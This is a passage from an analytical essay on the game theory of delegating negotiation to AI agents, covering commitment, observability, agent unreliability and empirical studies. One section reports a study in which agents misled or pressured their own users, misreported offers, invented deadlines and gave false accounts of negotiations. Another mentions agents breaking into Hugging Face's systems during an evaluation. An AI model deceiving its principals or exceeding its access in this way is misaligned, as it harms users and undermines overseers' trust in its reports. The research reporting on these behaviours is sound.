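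Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention cases in which one party knows about a missing contingency but keeps quiet because raising it would reveal something valuable. Principals may have a similar reason not to look closely at their agents. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or control, and that AI agents may require new rules. If a rule excused whatever a principal didn't foresee, testing an agent thoroughly could make Ada liable for conduct that the rule would otherwise have excused. Her ignorance would then be partly a choice, and an analyst would have to include "don't investigate" among her options.

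## Whether an unpredictable agent can serve as a commitment

Until now, Ada has chosen her brief without influencing Ben's. If Ben sees which agent she has sent before he chooses his own, her choice can change his, and she may then do better with an agent whose aims differ from hers. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. It is the theory's most distinctive prediction, because an agent that looks like a bad choice on its own can make sense as a way to influence a rival. Unpredictable agents seem likely to undermine this strategy, since Ben has little reason to adapt to an agent that might do anything.

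### Delegates who want something different

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows this. If the buyer says he won't go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $20,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a *commitment*, a choice made in advance, hard to reverse and visible to a rival, that changes what the rival does.

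A delegate can commit a principal by carrying instructions that are hard to change, such as an order from a board of directors that can't meet again for months, or by having aims of its own. For example, people may not believe a private citizen who threatens to sue after a car accident, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases. Schelling later added that it may be rational to choose an irrational agent.

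*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two competing firms, each with an owner and a manager. John Vickers published a similar model in 1985. The owners care only about profit, but they can reward their managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. Rewarding revenue makes a manager ignore part of the production cost. If a unit costs *c*, the manager acts as though it cost α*c*. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose how much to produce.

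Take a market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40. The numbers are invented, but Fershtman and Judd's formulas give these results:

| Contracts | Quantities | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward only profit | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| Only firm 1 rewards revenue (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both reward revenue (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

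Rewarding revenue has the same effect as the false costs that firms reported to their own agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's market. In the second row, firm 1's manager acts as if each unit cost 25, and firm 2's manager knows this and cuts back. When both owners reward revenue, both end up worse off.

If the firms sell different products and compete on price, the owners want mild managers instead, because a manager who is reluctant to cut prices gives the rival a reason to charge more too. For example, if each firm's sales are 40 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each unit costs 7, managers who maximise profit charge 18 and each firm earns 242. In the equilibrium between the owners, each manager acts as if a unit cost 8.50 and charges 19, and each firm earns 252.

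Some uncertainty about demand helps this argument. If the owners knew demand exactly, they could order a fixed output, and a manager with a fixed output doesn't react to a rival's contract. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners leave output to the manager because the manager will see market conditions that they can't, which is also a reason to deploy an AI agent. But the theory assumes that each manager responds to those conditions in a known way. An AI agent can commit Ada only if Ben can see it and is still free to respond, Ada can't easily withdraw it, and its conduct is predictable enough to be worth responding to.

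### Whether the rival can see the agent

If firm 1's contract is secret, firm 2's manager has no reason to cut back. When firm 1 produces 30 and firm 2 still produces 20, the price is 50 and firm 1 earns 300 instead of 400.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that rivals can't observe can still work as commitments. He argued that they can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. But he thought these conditions typically fail. Terms that exist only to motivate the agent or share risk may then commit the agent as a side effect.

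An AI model's training could have a similar side effect. Developers might, for safety reasons, train every model Ada could use to refuse certain concessions. If Ben knows this, he doesn't need to see her brief to know that her agent will refuse them. This extends Katz's argument to a case he didn't discuss.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) treats restrictions built into an AI as commitments and assumes that the other side can observe them. It mentions the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with details such as identity, provider, version and capabilities. The paper acknowledges that a card doesn't yet certify how the agent will behave. Ben might learn from the card who supplied Ada's agent, but not whether she had told it to be hard.

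Ben could also see the brief and misread it. An experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, shows why this might matter. A leader chooses first, and a follower then receives a signal of that choice. The payoffs resemble those of two firms choosing quantities, with the leader's first:

| | Follower cuts back | Follower doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
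| **Leader doesn't** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

With a perfect signal, the leader can expand and the follower's best reply is to cut back, which gives the leader 4.80. If both chose at once, the leader's dominant strategy would be not to expand, and the leader would get 3.20.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of a wrong signal eliminates the leader's advantage in any equilibrium without randomisation. In such an equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader has chosen and treats any contrary signal as an error. The leader has no reason to expand, because the signal won't change what the follower does.

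van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on leaving out mixed strategies. In Huck and Müller's game with a 1% error rate, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. A signal that the leader hasn't expanded is then right half the time, so the follower can't dismiss it. The follower always cuts back after a signal of expansion and does so about 49% of the time after the other signal. The leader's average payoff is 4.78, which is almost the full advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to more players and found that, except in special cases, at least one outcome of reasoning backwards from the last move approximately survives small errors.

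Huck and Müller tried the game on 120 economics students, with 20 pairs for each error rate and a new opponent in each of five rounds. In the last round, 14 of 20 leaders expanded when the signal was perfect, 19 when it was wrong 1% of the time, and 14 when it was wrong 10% of the time. With the 10% error rate, only 7 had expanded in the first round, so the students seem to have learned to use an advantage that they would not have in Bagwell's equilibrium. The students chose for themselves in a simple game and knew the odds that the signal was wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how well Ben would read a brief.

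The follower may also face a cost to observe the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost leaves equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't observe the action at all. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes but still choose better options more often than worse ones.

In Ada and Ben's negotiation, unlike in Huck and Müller's game, "hard" against "soft" is an equilibrium even when the principals choose at the same time. Errors in observation therefore can't rule out Ada's favourite result, but they also allow the opposite one. Ben may say "hard" whatever he sees and treat any sign that Ada has said "hard" as a mistake. Her best reply is then "soft". At a slip rate of 0.1, going first no longer guarantees her 4.33, and she might get 1.13.

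### Whether the principal can take it back

Suppose Ada has visibly told her agent to be hard and Ben says "hard" anyway. At a slip rate of 0.1, changing her brief to "soft" would now raise her payoff from 0.57 to 1.13. Ben gets 4.33 if she changes it and 0.57 if she can't, compared with the 1.13 he would have got by backing down at the start. He should therefore hold out if he thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that she will change the brief in time, so a fairly small doubt is enough to defeat her commitment.

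This is a serious problem for AI agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that even if someone modifies a model's weights so that it will take a promised action, its user could still shut it down. The paper describes smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay automatically when a condition is met, as more promising in the short term. Like Schelling's buyer with his bet, Ada could lock up money that she would lose if her agent conceded too much. The program would have to check whether the agent had done so, which is easier for a price than for a soft tone in a negotiation.

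Two agents could also show each other their code before they negotiate. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the other side may not be able to inspect all the code, and that somebody could change it after the inspection. A language model has both problems. Ben could read all its parameters without learning how it will bargain, and Ada could replace the brief after he finished.

A principal could try to make a commitment credible by deploying an agent that nobody can stop, even when something goes wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand over more control. It warns that this could be disastrous when the stakes are high, and gives the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system.

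Relying on a third party does not fully solve the problem either. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer whoever had taken the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. If a platform locked Ada's brief, Ben could make the platform a similar offer. A lock is also dangerous if both principals use one at the same time. In another of Schelling's examples, two bargainers send each other binding offers by letter, and each has signed before the other's letter arrives. If Ada and Ben both locked in "hard" this way, each would get 0.57.

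Some experimental evidence suggests that delegation binds people, though in a different sense. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a collective-risk game, in which players risk a loss if their group misses a shared target. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose a ready-made agent or programmed one in advance. The paper suggests that delegation kept people from changing course in response to others during the game. This kind of commitment protects people from their own reactions and doesn't require a rival to see the agent and back down. The paper also mentions studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

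### Whether the rival can predict it

If Ben sees Ada's brief without error and she cannot change it, the only remaining noise is in her agent's conduct. The table shows what happens in this case if she says "hard" and both agents slip independently at the same rate.

| Slip rate | Ben's best reply | Ada's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | soft | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | soft | 4.33 | 1.13 |
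| just below 1/3 | soft | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| just above 1/3 | hard | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | hard | 1.92 | 1.92 |

Ada's advantage shrinks gradually until the slip rate reaches 1/3, then disappears abruptly. Above that rate, Ben says "hard" whatever she does, and she gets the same payoff as if they had chosen at the same time. A few slips don't change Ben's best reply if he can see the agent's brief. But when he can misread the brief, he might ignore it even if misreadings are very rare.

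When the principals choose at the same time, the reliability of Ada's agent doesn't affect which instruction is best for her. When she goes first, whether Ben backs down depends on how reliable he thinks her agent is. She can therefore do better with a less reliable agent if Ben thinks it is more reliable. If her agent slips 10% of the time but he believes the rate is 40%, he will say "hard", and the best she can do is say "soft" and get 1.13. If it slips 40% of the time but he believes the rate is 10%, he will say "soft" and she will get 3.82, assuming his own agent slips 10% of the time.

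Slips in conduct can even repair some of the damage from errors in observation. Adolph (1996), whom Huck and Müller cite, added such slips to Bagwell's model. In Huck and Müller's game, suppose the follower is sure that the leader meant not to expand, but then receives a signal of expansion. If leaders do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time and signals are wrong 1% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that the leader has expanded, so the follower should cut back. Whenever slips are more common than misreadings, the follower should believe the signal, and the equilibrium in which followers ignore it disappears. Slips could help Ada in this way only if Ben can watch what her agent does, for instance in its opening offers, and still change his own agent's brief.

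### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling didn't think a threat had to be certain. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) considers threats of disasters that would hurt both sides. Somebody who says "I *may* do it" is leaving the decision for later, and the rival can guess that they will decide against it. The exception is a threat whose outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. If two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even though neither wants it to.

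Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that has a known, small chance each day of starting a war. Its owner starts the wheel and shows the rival that nobody can stop it until the rival complies. The uncertainty has to come from events that nobody fully controls, because Schelling thought that keeping a rival guessing about one's motives might look like a bluff.

An AI agent partly meets this condition, because Ada can't decide exactly what it will do. But if she can shut it down, Ben still has to guess what she will do, and he may well guess that she will stop it before it does her serious harm. Schelling's argument applies best to an agent that acts too quickly for her to intervene, or one she has visibly given up the power to stop.

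Ben must also be able to reduce the danger by giving way. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a "hard" brief for Ada's agent, the chance of a collapse is 81% if Ben briefs his own agent to be "hard" and 9% if he briefs it to be "soft". With a slip rate of 0.4, the figures are 36% and 24%. When the agents are unreliable, Ben has much less control over the risk and gains little by backing down. If Ada's agent walked out of a quarter of its negotiations at random, he would have no reason to be soft. He would have a reason if it walked out more often the harder he pushed, even if nobody could predict exactly when it would leave.

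A brief that responds to Ben's agent can work at higher slip rates than a plain "hard". If Ben's agent moves first, Ada can tell hers to match whatever it does. Even if both agents slip 40% of the time, Ben's best instruction is then "soft", which gives him 2.12, while "hard" gives him 2.08. Ada gets 2.44, compared with 1.92 from a plain "hard". This brief works up to a slip rate of 3/7, or about 43%. With more reliable agents, she does better with a plain "hard", as long as Ben can see it and she can't take it back. These figures extend the running example and are not Schelling's.

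In some games, the best commitment available is a lottery between actions. Schelling describes one in which a player gets 2 without a commitment and also gets 2 by committing firmly to either of two actions. Committing to the player's preferred action drives the rival away. Committing to the other attracts the rival but gives the player less than the preferred action would if the rival stayed. The player can get almost 2.6 by committing to choose the preferred action just under 60% of the time, because the remaining chance of the other action is enough to attract the rival. Rivals might not trust a private roll of the dice, but an agent told to take the preferred action would produce the right odds by itself if it was known to take the other one by mistake slightly more than 40% of the time.

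Threats of this kind have a cost, because they may go off when the rival has done nothing wrong. Schelling compares this to a guard dog that sometimes bites people who aren't trespassing. Let π be the probability that the threat is carried out if the rival defies it, *a*π the probability that it goes off even if the rival complies, and *Y* the threatener's loss when it does. If compliance is worth 1 to the threatener, the threat is worth making only if

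(1 − *a*π) − *a*π*Y* > 0

With *Y* = 9 and *a* = 1/4, π has to be below 40%. If the rival gains 1 by getting away with defiance and loses 4 when punished, π also has to be above 20%, ignoring the rival's own risk from accidents. The best threat sets π just above the lower limit. A principal who wanted to use an AI agent like this would need to know how often it retaliates both when provoked and when unprovoked. If it retaliated by accident more than half as often as it did when provoked, no value of π would satisfy both limits.

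The same kind of risk can remove the advantage of going first even when the agents are fairly reliable. If a collapse left Ada and Ben with −20 each instead of nothing, and each agent slipped 10% of the time, Ben would still choose "soft" if Ada chose "hard". But his agent would sometimes be hard by mistake, so Ada would average only 2.53. If she chose "soft", Ben's best reply would again be "soft", and she would average 2.77. Schelling noted that such a threat may exist whether or not anyone realises it. Here, the chance of a slip by Ben's agent deters Ada even though he has told it to give way.

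## How well people foresee their own agents, and what testing adds

Ada's best brief depends on what she believes about Ben's agent, and whether Ben gives way depends on what he believes about hers. The argument for treating Ada and Ben as the players therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that principals know how likely the agents are to do each thing, or choose as if they knew. Two studies come close to testing this premise. One is about what people infer from seeing a model answer a question, and the other is about what people notice after an agent has traded for them.

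### What people infer from a single answer

Nobody can try a language model on everything, so people try it on a few things and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses in an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers never named the model. They collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

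For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise the pairs where it did. Given one pair of each kind, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time. Its predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

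The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and compared them with the answers of eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that people were certain of success on every question the model got right and certain of failure on every question it got wrong. The score also depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a sensible person uses the model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With this weighting, people's beliefs matched GPT-4 best (0.569) and Alpaca worst (0.466). If a wrong answer matters 99 times as much as a right one, the person should be 99% sure the model is right before using it. With that weighting, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca best (0.392).

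The claim that more capable models can do worse where people choose to use them is based on this tiny gap. The level of the scores is more informative than their order. At the 99% standard, almost all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the figures imply that people would have given each of the eight models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to fail. If Ada were that poor a judge of when her agent would fail, she could still use it for tasks where mistakes do little harm, but she shouldn't give it access to her bank account.

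A more capable model can be worse in use even without such data. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all their mathematics, including the part it can't do. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it then performs worse on average because the user gives it questions it can't answer.

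All eight models are now obsolete, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as they learned more about what models can do. The respondents also saw only one answer before judging, whereas a principal would normally see many. The study therefore shows how poor first impressions can be, but it did not measure how well an experienced principal would do.

### What people noticed after their agents had traded

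In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Each employee had a $100 budget. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and the employees could not step in.

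Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They didn't learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until after a survey.

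People did better with Opus. The table gives the estimated differences. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
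| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are fairly large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a person's broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for the same person to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

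On these estimates, a principal gets better prices with Opus whatever model the other side uses. But if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents. If Opus cost each side an extra dollar per deal, and prices were all that mattered, this would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This inference from the estimates leaves out the extra deals that Opus agents made. It also assumes that principals know Opus gets them better prices, which the survey puts in doubt.

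In the survey, people rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. People also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

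Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because 28 people is a small sample. The result would be significant only if at least 20 of them preferred the Opus bundle. Even if 70% of people in general preferred it, a sample this size would reach 20 only about half the time. The bundles also contained different second-hand goods, which probably mattered more than small price differences. For example, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. With nearly three purchases and three sales per person in each market, the price differences add up to about $14 per person, which is easy to miss.

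The employees' bargaining instructions made little measurable difference to prices. Some had asked for friendly bargaining, and others had told their agents to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more, which was not significant either. The agents did follow some instructions. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent played that part. Anthropic says its finding about prices is somewhat in tension with an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect the results.

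This is a problem for Ada, whose only moves so far have been the instructions "be hard" and "be soft". An instruction with no effect on the outcome is equivalent to a slip rate of 1/2. If her agent were like these, her real choice would be which model to send, and the rows of the deployment game would need to include models as well as instructions.

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, so they may have viewed the agents unusually favourably. More importantly, they didn't choose their model, and nobody asked them to predict how it would do. So the study measures whether people notice how well an agent has done, not whether they can predict it.

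Even under the "as if" version of the premise, a firm that chooses by trial and error has to see which model earned most. The employees mostly had only their impressions to judge by. The researchers found the advantage by comparing prices across 782 deals, and a firm that kept similar records could do the same.

### Filling in the payoff table by experiment

A principal who doesn't trust their impressions of the agents can run them against each other before choosing. The average results become the payoffs in an empirical game, which the principal can build without explaining why the agents behave as they do.

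Madmon and Tennenholtz took the data for their empirical game from GLEE, a public collection of economic games between language models. In GLEE's bargaining task, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. Delay makes the money worth less to each of them, and they get nothing if they never agree. Any of 13 models can play either role, so the table has 169 cells.

Shapira and colleagues used the same collection, which covers 80,100 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion, to study what happens when somebody releases a new model. They made a separate table for each set of market rules, such as whether the agents could send messages and how many rounds they had. This makes each table more specific but leaves less data for each cell. The 13,021 completed persuasion games, for example, are spread over eight sets of rules and 169 pairs of models, so each cell has fewer than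 ten games on average.

With so few games, some estimated payoffs will be wrong by enough to change the equilibrium. The study makes more than 50,000 comparisons, but these don't fix the problem because they reuse the same estimates with different subsets of the 13 models. The figures are better evidence that a new model can change the outcome than of exactly how often it does.

The running example shows how much testing a principal might need. Suppose Ben says "hard". Ada's best reply depends on whether his agent slips more than 1/3 of the time. If she can test the same model with the same instruction and sees two slips in 20 trials, she can rule out a rate of 1/3 at the usual 95% level. If the true rate is 40%, she needs a little over 200 trials to have an even chance of showing that it exceeds 1/3.

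She could instead ignore slips and just compare average payoffs, as the analyst of an empirical game does. With both slip rates at 40%, "hard" averages 1.92 and "soft" averages 1.88, but her payoff from a single negotiation can be anything from 0 to 5. She would therefore need about 17,000 negotiations with each instruction for an even chance of showing that "hard" is better. Knowing something about how the agents fail can greatly reduce the testing she needs.

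Ada may not care, since choosing wrongly would lower her payoff by only 0.04. But Ben would care, because he gets 1.92 if she says "hard" and 2.68 if she says "soft". Testing that is enough for a principal who wants a good payoff can therefore be far too little for an analyst who wants to predict what the principals will do.

### Separating the model, the provider and the prompt

A principal also wants to know which part of an agent to change. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied this question in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier's agent and a retailer's agent. The supplier makes a product for 30 a unit and the retailer sells it for 60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. They ran on nine models: a top, middle and basic model each from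 OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model played against itself. More capable models captured more of the possible profit, from 91.0% for the basic models to 98.9% for the top ones. The basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the top ones.

The common failures would have been easy for a principal to find. At a rate of 19.2%, a principal has a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss-making contract in 15 trials. At 0.6%, it would take about 500 trials for the same chance. A few dozen tests can therefore show that a basic model needs supervision, but they are too few to show that a better model can do without it.

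The split of the profit depended more on the provider. When models played against themselves, the retailer's agent got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A principal still can't use these results to choose a model, because they fill only the cells of the payoff matrix in which both sides use the same one. To find an equilibrium, the analyst also needs to know what happens when one side switches models.

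Liang and Xu therefore ran another 1,440 negotiations between the three providers' top models. Google's model got 67% of the profit as the buyer and 48% as the seller. Alibaba's got only 27% as the seller, even though it was highly capable. In Project Deal, the more capable model got better prices, but both models came from the same company. A principal who always chose the most capable model could do badly as a seller in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

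The prompt had the largest effect on the division of profit. Each agent's prompt stated how patient both sides were, using numbers that set how much a deal's value shrank with each round of delay. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of profit that the experiment's design could explain, though that figure depends partly on the range of patience Liang and Xu tested, 0.4 to 0.9. A principal can choose the number freely, even if it misstates the real effect of delay, so choosing it is a strategic move, much like firms reporting false costs to their own agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's market.

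The prompt mattered a lot here but little in Project Deal. One likely reason is that both agents knew both patience figures, whereas an employee's request for aggressive bargaining was private. A claim to be patient gives the other side a reason to concede if they can see it, much as a commitment does. The patience figures also changed what the agents were trying to maximise, while the employees' instructions mostly concerned style.

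Liang and Xu compared the results with the equilibrium for fully rational bargainers, who would settle after 1.25 rounds on average. The agents took 2.98 rounds and, after the cost of delay, kept about 66% of the possible profit instead of the predicted 96%. A principal who used game theory to forecast the agents' behaviour would have been badly wrong, but could have made a roughly correct forecast by running a few hundred trials. This supports applying the theory to the principals and measuring what the agents do.

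### Averages from the wrong settings

A measured payoff is useful only if the test resembles the actual deal. Each cell in the GLEE tables averages over games with different stakes and costs of delay. Madmon and Tennenholtz assume that each side chooses a model once for a whole population of bargaining tasks. That could suit a firm with thousands of small contracts, if those contracts resemble the benchmark games. It suits Ada less well if she has one car to sell, because the model with the best average may be a poor choice for that sale.

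Even a small change in the setting can alter the equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied firms that choose a pretrained pricing program and how fast it should keep learning. They measured collusion on a scale from 0% (competitive profits) to 100% (the profits of a perfect cartel). When both firms had production costs of 1, there were two equilibria, one with about 70% collusion and the other with about 50%. When both had costs of 0.8, collusion was lower because undercutting was more attractive.

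When one firm had costs of 1 and the other 0.8, the lower-cost firm chose competitive programs and collusion didn't last. Earlier researchers found 75.9% collusion between firms with even more unequal costs, but they gave both firms the same algorithm settings instead of letting each choose its own. A regulator who relied on either result alone could badly misjudge a market with different costs.

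Test results also depend on the opponent. Luo and colleagues found that programs trained together could reach more than 80% collusion, while programs trained separately could earn less than competitive profits if they met without a chance to adapt. So when the researchers built their empirical games, they never matched a program with itself or its training partner. Ada would make the mistake they avoided if she tested her agent only against a copy of itself. She can buy the model Ben uses if she knows which one it is, but she can't test against his brief unless he shows it to her.

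Test results also go out of date when new models are released. Shapira and colleagues found that the regulator's chosen market rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the releases they compared, depending on the type of game and the regulator's aim. Letting the regulator ban a model as well made it more common for a release to shift payoffs from one side to the other without anyone using the new model. In bargaining with a regulator who wanted fairness, nobody used the new model in 25.0% of the cases where one side gained and the other lost, and allowing one ban raised that share to 40.6%. A new model can change the regulator's best combination of rules and bans, so giving the regulator more options doesn't necessarily make the outcome more stable.

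### Whether the cost of learning counts

When agents learn as they operate, the analyst has to decide when to start counting their results. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, show how much can depend on this decision. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and whichever charges less gets all the customers. Each firm uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how profitable each price will be and updates the estimates after every round. Each firm chooses how fast its program updates the estimates, how much weight it gives to future profits, and how often it explores by charging a random price.

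Exploration lowers profits, because many random prices are bad ones. Most earlier studies left out this loss by measuring profits only after the programs had finished learning. The programs typically explored a lot at first and then gradually stopped, and the studies found that they could learn to keep prices high. Carissimo and colleagues instead averaged profits over all 40,000 rounds. They found a single equilibrium, in which both programs keep charging a random price about 28% of the time and profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

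They conclude that the high prices in earlier studies would require the firms to coordinate their settings, because gradually stopping exploration isn't a best response when learning costs count. A firm that will use its program for ten years could reasonably care more about the later profits. But the analyst has to know which profits the principals care about, and can't learn this from the records of play.

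This experiment also shows how quickly a payoff table can grow. With ten values for each of the three settings, each firm had 1,000 options, so there were a million combinations to test. Simulating each combination 40 times would have taken about 4,630 days on a single machine, and took a week on many. A principal choosing a brief in ordinary English has far more than 1,000 options, so any empirical game of briefs can include only a small selection. An equilibrium in that selection may no longer be one when another brief is added.

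### Agents that behave differently when the user is present

Most tests give an agent written instructions and leave it alone, but many principals will stay involved, answering questions and approving the final deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In half, neither side had a user present. In the other half, one side's agent could consult a user, who also had to approve the deal. Another language model played the user.

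With a user present, that side's payoff rose by an average of 13.7%. The gain ranged from about 36% in a simple sale to nothing detectable in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. The agents also bargained harder. They told the other side that a flexible preference of the user's was a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 3% without.

The agents also behaved worse. In 14.3% of negotiations with a user, the agent misled or improperly pressured its own user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer or inventing a deadline. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of negotiations with false or otherwise improper statements to the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. None of this misconduct had a measurable effect on the agent's payoff, so a principal who tested agents only by their payoffs would have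 missed it.

Pan and colleagues then tried a passive user, who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain in payoff disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of negotiations. The gain therefore seems to depend on what the user tells the agent, while much of the misconduct occurs even when the user gives no input.

These results call for caution because a language model judged which behaviour counted as misconduct, and real people may affect agents differently from simulated ones. The main comparison also varied how agents learned the user's preferences, as well as whether a user was present. An agent without a user found the preferences in its prompt, whereas an agent with a user had to ask.

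The payoff table can include the user's presence as another option, just as it could include monitoring. Ada would test "hard and left alone" and "hard and consulted" separately. The effect may surprise her, because the agents in this experiment behaved worse with a user around, whereas monitoring made her agent more reliable in the earlier example. But the users weren't really monitoring the negotiation, since they could see only their own conversations with the agent.

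Misreporting also makes it harder for Ada to improve her forecasts. Agents gave their users false or misleadingly incomplete accounts of the negotiation in 13% of cases. If Ada estimates her agent's slip rate from its own reports, her estimate may be wrong however many negotiations she counts, so she needs the transcripts, or at least the signed contracts.

### Tests that rule an option out

A test can change a principal's choice without producing a full payoff table. Suppose a developer finds, shortly before releasing a model, that it sometimes does things its users haven't authorised. The developer can cancel the release simply because it judges this conduct unacceptable, without estimating how the model would fare against other people's agents. Cancelling would also remove an option for every principal who might have used the model, which could change the equilibrium among the remaining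 options.

Testing also has risks, because the agents have to act before anyone can observe what they do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation.

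## Whether the people who deploy agents are rational enough for the theory

The case for analysing Ada and Ben began with the fact that their agents don't play like rational players, but people often don't either. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the time, knowledge and computing power to find the best option, and usually settle for one that seems good enough. This is called *bounded rationality*. If Ada chooses her brief this way, applying the theory to her instead of her agent may run into the same problem. This *regress objection* is an inference from Simon's general criticism, which was not about AI agents. It threatens the premise that each principal picks the option with the highest expected utility, which Madmon and Tennenholtz simply assume.

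People who deploy agents may also be worse than average at the decisions they hand over. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to use agents either to improve decisions they would otherwise make badly or to get decisions of similar or lower quality with much less effort. But choosing a negotiator usually takes less skill than negotiating, just as people who know no law can still hire a lawyer. The objection is therefore stronger when Ada has to write the agent's brief herself than when she picks from a short menu of agents.

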